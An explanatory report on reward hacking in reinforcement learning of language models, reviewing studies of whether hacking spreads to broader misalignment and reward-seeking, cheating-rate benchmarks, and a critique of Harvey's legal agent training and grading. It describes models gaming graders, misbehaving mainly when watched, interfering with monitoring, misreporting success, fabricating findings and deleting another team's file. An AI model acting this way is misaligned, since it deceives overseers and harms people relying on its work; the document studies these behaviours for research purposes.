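Removing every hack takes a lot of resources. *MiMo-V2.6* reports a hacking rate below 2%, which would still allow up to 500 hacked rollouts in each step of about 25,000. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what else a policy learns when hacking is rewarded, and the evidence on this conflicts.

The case for a very low limit on hacking began with a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Researchers taught a model about possible hacks through synthetic documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from the company's production training. After hacking exceeded 2% of episodes, the point they defined as its onset, scores for misaligned behaviour rose on all six of their evaluations. The scores did not rise in a comparison run that penalised hacking.

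In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger experiment on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The company trained it on 80 hackable environments, and it hacked in 40% of episodes. It misbehaved mainly when a grader was present. This suggests that the model had learned to pursue reward, more than that it had become generally malicious.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this tendency directly. Working at OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, they define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that graders reward one coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite. The second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

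$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model uses style $f$, and $G$ and $D$ show which style the grader and the other authority prefer. If the copies use the style 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A single copy would not be enough, because a model that reads about graders liking a style may assume that users like it too.

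The researchers applied this test to successive checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The model's willingness to keep the promise depended on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty, much more so at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

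Researchers found evidence on the other side when they used reinforcement learning to train two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, on varied coding environments with many possible hacks. The training included no documents describing the hacks. Both models learned to hack and did so more often in some unfamiliar environments. But they scored about zero on the six evaluations that Anthropic had used in 2025, except that Kimi K2.5 interfered somewhat with monitoring, as it had before training.

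*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, used four small games with flaws that models could exploit, such as a metric that rewarded copied text or a score based on the models' own claims of correctness. Here too, some exploits carried over to other games, but only in limited ways. Ordinary performance scores sometimes held steady or improved while an exploit spread, so a builder could not have relied on them to detect it.

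| Training | Models | Behaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about hacks, then reinforcement learning on production coding tasks | Anthropic model, 2025 | Misalignment rose on all six evaluations |
| Reinforcement learning on 80 hackable environments | Early Claude Opus 4.8 | Misbehaviour mainly with a grader present |
| Reinforcement learning on varied coding tasks, without documents | GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 | More hacking, almost no broader misalignment |
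| Reinforcement learning in four small games | Several language models | Limited transfer of exploits |

The documents might explain the difference if they taught the 2025 model to treat many separate tricks as one forbidden kind of behaviour. However, misalignment also spread in a version that used a prompt instead of documents. When the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with documents on open-weight models, it found consistent hacking but only occasional misalignment. The models themselves, their earlier safety training or the amount of reinforcement learning may therefore matter more.

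The training method could matter too. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. After GPT-4.1 learned from examples of hacking that did minor harm, its rate of successful hacking on tasks involving serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks covered different subjects but had similar structures, which would make transfer easier. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 also became broadly misaligned after imitation training on bad examples.

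The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. The two open-weight models changed most where the reward was clear or easy to guess, and Anthropic's Opus checkpoint misbehaved mainly where there was a grader. Both results fit a model that has learned to look for reward. Højmark and colleagues also found a larger grader gap in two reward hackers they deliberately trained from the same open-weight models. On one coding style, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points for GPT-OSS-120B but changed far less for Kimi K2.5.

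Few of the environments in these studies involved office work, and many of the hacks defeated software tests. An agent that pads a memo or flatters a grader might learn something quite different. Nobody has shown whether this kind of padding or flattery generalises to worse behaviour.

For an office environment, the wasted training is reason enough to repair any hack that keeps recurring. The dispute over wider effects matters most when the builder discovers a hack late. The ICML paper reports that in several cases, exploits learned by reinforcement learning were harder to remove than the same exploits learned by imitation. This favours repairing the environment and returning to a checkpoint from before the hack spread, instead of penalising the hack from then on. Restarting the whole run can be expensive (Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger *MiMo-V2.6* model),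 so regular checkpoints are worth the storage.

### What a low hacking rate shows

Once training ends, a builder may want to compare the model with others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

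Gray Swan's definition of reward hacking covers crossing a boundary to reach a goal as well as exploiting a score. For instance, one agent that had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. A record check would catch the equivalent in an office task.

Twenty-five scenarios are enough to separate Gemini 3.8 Flash from the leaders, but not to rank the leaders precisely. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenarios come from only 11 environments, so they are not fully independent. An average can also hide frequent cheating in a single scenario. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. A model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios could still, at 95% confidence, be prone to cheating in up to 11% of similar ones.

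Cheating rates reported elsewhere vary because they come from different situations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Neither figure predicts how often an agent will cheat on a consent memo.

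A low rate of reward hacking may mean that the model has learned to do the work as intended, or it may mean that the model behaves well where it thinks someone is checking. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the task indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. If the data had indicated that the grader rewarded odd numbers, the same tendency to follow the grader would have produced a correct answer and looked like obedience.

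Penalties during training can make the two explanations harder to separate, since a policy may learn which hacks the monitor detects instead of learning not to hack. Planted shortcuts like those of Roth and colleagues help distinguish the explanations, but a model may recognise the shortcuts as tests.

A builder can run the consent task in two versions, one that mentions scoring and one that reads like an ordinary request from a partner, and compare how many contracts the agent opens. A large difference would be evidence of reward-seeking, but a small one would prove little, because a model may distrust statements about grading in its prompt. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning instead.

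## Judging a legal training run: Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Most of the evidence on reward hacking comes from code, short written answers and small office tasks. Harvey, the legal AI company, has published a large set of legal environments and the results of training a model on them. Some of the tasks closely resemble the consent memo, so the training run is a good case for trying the earlier checks.

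### The benchmark, the law firm and the data rooms

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes LAB, a benchmark of 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. In each task, the agent receives a request of about 50 words and a folder of client documents, and must produce work that a lawyer can review. Experts wrote more than 75,000 yes-or-no criteria, about 60 per task.

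One task closely resembles the consent memo. A buyer plans to acquire a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions, for $458 million, and the agent has to find the change-of-control provisions in a data room that mixes eight important contracts with other papers that may not matter. The rubric has 57 criteria for nine planted issues, covering the facts of each issue, its severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. Some criteria require the agent to combine several documents, for instance to reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently. An agent that stopped at the first problem in each contract would lose points.

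LAB counts a task as complete only if the work meets every criterion, a rule called all-pass grading. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that identifies eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the terms of the deal or surface after closing.

Harvey later added a synthetic law firm, Calderwood & Harkness, with 266 matters (pieces of client work), 9,288 files and 250 tasks (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026, *LAB*). Each matter starts as a specification of about 1,000 tokens, which sets facts such as a 10% escrow and assigns them to particular documents. A pipeline then generates 10 to 200 documents around those facts. The correct answers come from the specifications, so reviewers can check these short specifications instead of 108 million tokens of files.

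That shortcut for reviewers could penalize correct answers. If the pipeline happened to write a 10% escrow into a matter whose specification didn't mention one, an agent that found it would lose credit. This is an inference, but a builder could test for it by having a model search the finished files for every specified feature. The files show no sign yet of an easy giveaway. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 met only about half the criteria, mostly because they stopped searching too soon. Neither had trained on the firm, though, and a model that had might find patterns they missed.

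Harvey has also built several synthetic data rooms for company acquisitions. *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence* (Pereyra, 2026) describes one of them in the most detail. It contains more than 3,500 documents for the sale of an invented security company, in a deal loosely modelled on Google's purchase of Wiz. Some of the planted issues are single clauses. Others are missing documents, such as proof that the company owns or leases its offices. An agent can't detect those gaps by searching for a suspicious phrase.

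### Training GLM-5.1

In 2026, Harvey and Applied Compute, a model-training company, used reinforcement learning on LAB to train the open-weight model GLM-5.1. According to Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, the share of criteria the model met rose from 0.853 to 0.913, and the share of tasks on which it met every criterion rose from 0.059 to 0.126. The original and trained models ran in the same improved harness, so the harness doesn't account for these gains.

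GPT-5 Mini graded the work, marking four criteria in each call. To choose the grader, Applied Compute's researchers collected agent work on 50 tasks with more than 2,500 criteria and had several candidate graders mark it three times each. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with each other on more than 95% of criteria. The researchers treated these shared verdicts as correct, and GPT-5 Mini matched more than 97% of them.

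This is a sensible check, and it used real agent output instead of short answers. The 180 test tasks have about 10,000 criteria, or about 56 each, so a 3% disagreement is about 1.7 marks per task. Training raised the average score by 6 percentage points, or about 3.4 marks per task.

A constant error rate would affect both scores about equally and mostly cancel out. For false credits to explain the whole gain, GPT-5 Mini would have to wrongly credit about 600 more criteria after training than before, on top of an initial disagreement of about 300. That is possible, but Mahmoud and colleagues saw no upward trend in exploitation with their strong grader, so it would be surprising if all of Harvey's gain were false.

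The 97% figure leaves out the hardest criteria, those on which the two stronger models disagreed. Suppose these were 5% of the total and GPT-5 Mini was wrong on half of them. Its overall error rate would be 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 5.4%, which is about 3 wrong marks per task.

The figure also combines false credits with false rejections, and Harvey doesn't publish the split. If 15% of the criteria in the sample were unmet, as they were for untrained GLM-5.1, GPT-5 Mini could have credited anywhere from none of the unmet criteria, if every disagreement was a false rejection, to about a fifth of them, if every disagreement was a false credit.

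### Failures that cluster

If criteria failed independently, a model that meets 91.3% of them would complete a 56-criterion task with probability

$$0.913^{56} \approx 0.006.$$

If failures were independent, the trained model would have completed about 0.6% of tasks. It completed 12.6%, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks, leaving others with none. The same was true before training, when the model completed 5.9% of tasks rather than the 0.01% or so expected from independent failures.

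Some clustering is natural because tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of criteria. An agent that misreads a clause can also fail every criterion on one issue, and if an output file is missing, the agent fails nearly all the criteria for that task.

All-pass grading also magnifies grader errors. If a grader wrongly rejected 1% of met criteria at random, a perfect memo would pass only 57% of the time. Wrongly marking one criterion as met could also pass a task that the agent had failed by that criterion alone. The rise from 0.059 to 0.126 is about 12 more completed tasks out of 180, so a few grading errors could change it noticeably.

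A model's score on LAB also depends on how the test is set up. Kimi reports that its open-weight model, Kimi K3, completed 26.7% of tasks in a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That version used one Gemini grader and a minimal harness, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). The same model completed only 12.9% in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses two graders and Harvey's own tools. The two versions also differ in other ways. The gap between the scores is about twice the gain from training GLM-5.1, so a builder should compare all-pass scores only when the harness, graders and tasks are the same.

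Vals AI also lists faults that Harvey has since corrected in LAB's private set of 120 test tasks. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could satisfy and replaced a source document that didn't match its task. Under all-pass grading, an agent must satisfy every criterion to pass a task, so the 17 criteria could have made up to 14% of the tasks impossible to pass.

Any credit for an impossible criterion must be a grader error. A builder could therefore keep a few of these criteria, exclude them from the reward, and watch whether a policy starts to receive credit for them during training.

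### Whether the gains are legal competence

Harvey concludes that the improvements "reflect real legal competence". It traces part of the gain to three changes in the model's behaviour, measured by how many criteria went from failed to passed. The model delivered an output file more reliably (185 criteria), gave more exact figures (243) and referred to the source documents more accurately (70).

The file criteria are the weakest support for Harvey's conclusion. Producing a memo that was previously missing is useful to a lawyer, but it has little to do with law. Because a task with a missing file fails nearly all its criteria, as few as four tasks could account for all 185. Without those criteria, the overall gain would have been about 4 points instead of 6.

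Harvey's example task shows how such a failure can mix with legal ones. The agent had to write a memo on a proposed acquisition of a company called Prism. Untrained GLM-5.1 scored 0.061. It wrote its own document script, which crashed, and then looked for the file in the wrong folder. Its draft also concentrated on the wrong acquisitions. The trained model scored 0.803. It used the harness's script and a tool that checks the finished file. It also cited the relevant pricing email by date and calculated what share of Prism's revenue came from certain exclusive contracts. The improvement in producing the file might disappear in a different harness, but the improvement in legal analysis should not.

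The gain in exactness is better evidence. The untrained model often rounded figures mid-calculation, for example from 1.9 to 2, and a client would care about that. But a precise figure can still be wrong, and a real reference may not support the claim attached to it. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should judge a legal claim by whether its authority exists, applies, is current and supports the proposition. Documents in a data room need the same checks. If the memo cites an email of 12 August as evidence of a price agreement, someone has to open the email and see whether it describes one.

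Harvey also observed fewer invented findings, which is encouraging because the reward had no explicit penalty for them. But the 70 criteria in this group are about references to the documents, and they can't detect an invention in a part of the memo that no criterion covers.

Later results confirm that LAB's criteria had a gap here. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* compares every finished document with the task's source files and gives a task no credit if it finds a material hallucination, meaning an invention that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Artificial Analysis added this check after Harvey's studies found that hallucinations strongly affected which work legal professionals preferred.

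| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Tasks completed, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |

Meta's Muse Spark met more of the criteria but made 28 times as many material fabrications. A training run that rewarded only the criteria would have favoured Muse Spark's memos. There is no evidence that GLM-5.1 learned to fabricate in this way, but its score of 0.913 can't rule it out.

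### Reading fewer documents

During training, GLM-5.1 read less while its score rose. In the Prism example, its calls to the document reader fell from 44 to 24, and the text returned by all its tools fell from 461,000 tokens to 250,000. This could point to a shortcut in the files.

Harvey interprets the change as efficiency, and its examples support that. The untrained model opened a spreadsheet that returned more than 200,000 characters, while the trained one read only part of an email and searched the others for a relevant phrase. But Harvey used a generation pipeline to help create LAB's documents and scenarios, so the model could also have learned where that pipeline tends to put the important facts. Either kind of learning would raise scores on test tasks from the same pipeline.

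Even when an agent saves tokens without cheating, its efficiency could cause problems in a large data room. Pereyra says that agents already tend to search efficiently when due diligence requires them to search completely. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that agents that read widely before drafting, in some cases more than 90% of the documents, had all-pass scores 0.4 points higher on average. This difference is small and shows only a correlation, but it suggests counting how many of the important documents the trained model opens, as well as how many tokens it saves.

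### The missing tests

Harvey's post reports no new check of GPT-5 Mini on the trained model's outputs and no blind comparison by lawyers. The table lists tests that would fill these gaps and settle the other doubts. Each test should include the untrained model for comparison.

| Doubt | Test |
|---|---|
| The gain comes mostly from delivering files | Compare scores only on tasks where both models delivered a readable file |
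| The model learned one harness | Run both models in a different harness |
| The grader gives more false credits after training | Have a reference panel mark both models' work |
| Exact figures and references are wrong | Recalculate the figures and open the cited passages |
| Memos contain inventions that no criterion covers | Check every factual claim against the source files |
| The model learned the generator's habits | Repeat the partial-input tests |
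| Lawyers don't find the memos better | Have lawyers choose between unlabelled pairs |
| The skill doesn't carry over to real deals | Use files from completed sales that the builders have never seen |

The panel check would be fairly cheap. GPT-5 Mini credited a net total of about 600 more criteria after training, so the number of newly credited criteria was probably somewhat higher. Stronger models could regrade all of these to calculate an exploitation rate, and should also regrade a sample of the other criteria to measure false rejections. Harvey had already used similar grading for LAB's initial results, when Grupen and colleagues graded each run several times with models from different families and averaged the results. In the GLM-5.1 run, however, GPT-5 Mini both supplied the reward and scored the final model.

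A panel would still apply the same rubric, so only the lawyers' comparison could show whether the rubric measures what lawyers value. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubric scoring against paired comparison. It took 30 tasks from an older Harvey benchmark and used different prompts to make Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers then scored some of the work by rubric and chose between pairs. The rankings from paired choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for rubric scores.

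The result depends on those rubrics and on the prompts producing real differences in quality. An experienced lawyer judged that the prompts created realistic variation, but another way of making good and bad memos might produce a smaller gap. Even so, a higher rubric score is weak evidence that lawyers would prefer the work. The paired choices also took less than half as long as the rubric scoring.

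Harvey could have run such a comparison. De la Roche (2025) describes an internal Harvey system in which lawyers see two pieces of work, choose one and explain why. If lawyers made one comparison for each of the 180 test tasks, the trained model would have to win at least 104 for luck to be an unlikely explanation. Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time for their 3,069 judgements at about $48,500, or $16 each. At that rate, 180 comparisons would cost about $3,000, though LAB's longer documents would probably take more time.

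None of these gaps is evidence that GLM-5.1 hacked its reward. Harvey reports no exploit, the example memo improved in ways a lawyer would recognise, and Harvey may have run checks that it left out of its blog post. The published evidence supports the claim that the model got better at completing LAB tasks, including some of their legal content, but not yet the broader claim that it is competent at legal work.

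Harvey's next published run resolved some of these doubts, but for a different model. In August 2026, Harvey introduced Tenet, which it trained from Kimi K3 on about 1,750 legal tasks. The reward combined the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, plus a bonus for perfect work. When rollouts in a group had nearly equal scores, the grader scored them again. This is a useful precaution because one undeserved point matters so much when scores are that close.

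Harvey also tested Tenet on benchmarks not used in its training and reported large gains on two of them, one on corporate law and one on contract negotiation. On the corporate-law test, Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness but used published scores for the other models. Untrained Kimi K3 rose from 58.8% to 67.5% in Harvey's harness, so part of Tenet's lead over the published scores comes from the harness, and 67.5% is the fairer baseline.

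### Loopholes in a simulated court

An exploit found in a simulated lawsuit might also work in a real court, whereas one found in a data room usually takes advantage of the simulation. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates a lawsuit in which a plaintiff and a defendant take turns choosing from 13 actions, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. Rules determine which actions are available and what they cost. A simulated judge grants motions and imposes sanctions with set probabilities.

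One recorded sequence consists of repeated, moderate document requests with settlement offers in between. Each request adds to the opponent's costs but stays below the level that would bring a sanction. The reward directly encouraged this by giving the trained agent 0.20 for each unit of burden it added to its opponent and subtracting only 0.01 for each unit of its own cost or burden. Under the definition used here, the tactic isn't reward hacking in LegalSim, because Badhe designed the environment to find such tactics.

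Training did not produce the most aggressive behaviour either. Badhe's exploit score rises with the costs and delays an agent imposes. As plaintiff, the trained agent averaged 1.3, compared with 15.8 for an untrained GPT-4o and 40.0 for a simple hand-written policy, yet it won most often. Part of the score is the opponent's fees divided by the agent's own, so an agent that spends almost nothing can score very high without doing much harm.

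If the document requests work only because the simulated judge's tendencies never change, whereas a real judge would lose patience after the tenth request, the agent has exploited a flaw in the simulator and learned something false about courts. The builder should then repair the simulated judge. LegalSim shows signs of such a flaw. Badhe writes that stricter sanctions reliably lower exploit scores, but the published averages barely change, from 24.6 with the most lenient setting to 25.7 with the strictest.

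If real courts also tolerate such requests, the simulator is accurate and the agent has found a weakness in legal procedure. Making the simulated judge stricter would only hide that weakness. The builder should change the reward so that the agent gains nothing by burdening the other side needlessly. The people who write court rules would have to fix the weakness. Badhe suggests making parties bear more of the costs when they impose a disproportionate burden on the other side.

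The agent's actions look the same in both cases, so reading a log isn't enough to tell them apart. An experienced litigator could identify which rule or habit of judges would stop the sequence, and court records could show how often that happens. Badhe has not yet compared the simulated tactics with real cases.

The distinction also matters for the consent task. A penalty for "avoiding the consent requirement" would apply to an agent that exploits the simulation by picking out six contracts by their file names. It would also apply to an agent that advises the buyer to purchase the company's shares instead of its assets, so that some restrictions on assignment may not apply. That advice uses a real feature of contract law, and a good lawyer might give it.
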